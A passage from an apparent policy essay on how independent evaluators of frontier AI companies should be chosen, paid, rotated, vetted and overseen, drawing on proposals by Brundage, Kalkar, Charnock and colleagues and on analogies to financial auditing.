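The weakness is similar to the one McCallum saw in contracts for central bankers, because the party that will be tempted to break the agreement also has to keep it in force. An AI company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. It also suggests that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that no company is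 bound alone. This would make signing easier, but it might also make it easier for companies to wait for others to sign first.

### Shares, later jobs and rotation

An evaluator the company didn't appoint can still have a reason to favour it, because many AI experts own shares in the companies they might evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. A stricter rule might exclude too many of the people who understand the technology.

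Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and more than ten to stay below 10%. Because there are few leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take work outside frontier AI. A pooled fund would keep an evaluator from depending on one company's fees, but the evaluator could then get all its income from the fund.

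An evaluator's future jobs are harder to regulate than her shares. Adolph found that central bankers may set policy to please the banks that could hire them later, and an evaluator could similarly try to please AI companies. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not join a company she has assessed. Charnock and colleagues would extend the ban to that company's competitors, and note that similar rules exist for bank supervisors and financial auditors.

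Making evaluators wait a short time before they can work for the company may not change much. If an evaluator discounts the future by 10% a year, a job worth 10 to her today is still worth 9 if she has to wait a year for it. The rule works much better if the company won't hold the job open. But people may refuse to become evaluators if a long wait closes off their best career options.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and their auditors in either direction. For example, someone who has just left an AI company couldn't immediately lead an audit of it. If a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit under somebody else. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help.

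An evaluator who has spent two years in a company's offices may come to see things as its staff do, even if she never wants a job there. To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, although each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. If there are too few people to rotate, the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review their findings instead.

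Rotating evaluators does little if the company also picks the next one. Gujarat's old scheme required rotation, but its audits were still unreliable.

### Too few evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. More than 100 of them were technical staff at one British government institute.

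Constant scrutiny, as some propose, would quickly use up such a small supply of evaluators. Keeping a team of six, the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, on each of four subjects at each of five companies all year would take 120 people. If each team moved to a different company once a year and needed two months to learn the new company's systems, those 120 people would do the work of 100.

However, the shortage of evaluators is mainly an argument against requiring many evaluations. A company that chooses its own evaluator must pick from the same few people, so the shortage has less bearing on who should choose. It does affect how well assignment works, because in a lottery between two candidates, neither may be good.

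One response is to use the most thorough audits only where they matter most. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth require continuous access and special technical checks, and the fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the third looked very difficult to achieve and the fourth infeasible.

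They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second, though they call these figures very uncertain. Two second-level audits a year for each of five companies would cost at least $10 million. Donors recently committed several times that amount to METR alone, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Training people takes longer, and the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would set aside part of its budget for training and for new evaluators.

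The levels are an instruction to auditors and don't change who appoints them. They make it harder to present a quick test as a full audit, provided someone other than the company checks which level the auditor reached.

### Security of access

A company might reasonably worry about letting an unfamiliar evaluator, chosen by a committee, examine its unreleased models. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, vet evaluators before they qualify for any work. The company could still require confidentiality and controlled rooms where nobody can copy data, but it could not use its own security checks to reject evaluators it found inconvenient. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal penalties.

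Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work inside a company is safer than giving them remote access, because the company can supply their laptops, record what they do on them and limit what leaves the building. They add that too much control over evaluators' notes can undermine their independence. There is a precedent in business mergers, where "clean teams" see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could give them an advantage.

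Rotation makes security harder, because an evaluator who moves from one AI company to the next takes along knowledge of the first company's methods. This problem arises whenever rivals share evaluators, no matter who assigns them.

When a company refuses a request for information, Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make a binding decision. If the company still doesn't provide the information, the evaluator could report that the evidence is insufficient, so the company wouldn't pass by staying silent. Brundage and colleagues are tougher. They want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company doesn't adequately justify its refusal. Arbitration would partly meet Buck's objection to assuming the worst, because the auditor would assume the worst only after a neutral party had found the refusal unjustified.

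### Who controls the body that assigns?

If a single body assigns all evaluators, anyone who wants lenient evaluations needs to influence only that body. Suppose 60% of companies would choose a lenient evaluator if they could, and there is a 20% chance that the industry captures the assigning body and gets lenient evaluators for every company. Assignment would then produce a third as many lenient evaluations on average as company choice, but if the body were captured, no company would have a strict evaluator.

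The proposals try to reduce this danger by dividing the work. Under the plan for a fund, lawmakers decide which systems need an evaluation, other bodies set the standards and judge the evaluators' work, and a public body approves the fund's budget. Companies have no role in running it. A weak point is that the fund administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators and reads their full reports, so only separate management would keep the findings from the people who assign evaluators their next job.

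Capture by a government is a different problem, since a government may want harsh evaluations of some companies and gentle ones of others. Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model. This nonprofit oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the commission's members at will. A similar body for AI could therefore be independent of the companies but not of the White House.

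Brundage and colleagues suggest designing the system to be legitimate in several countries and funding the oversight body from diverse sources, so that no single government controls it. A purely private body would be more independent of politicians, but it couldn't force companies to pay fees or admit an evaluator they disliked.

A lottery among the qualified bidders, like the one Gujarat now uses, would leave a captured committee with less to decide, but somebody would still have to decide which evaluators qualified for it.
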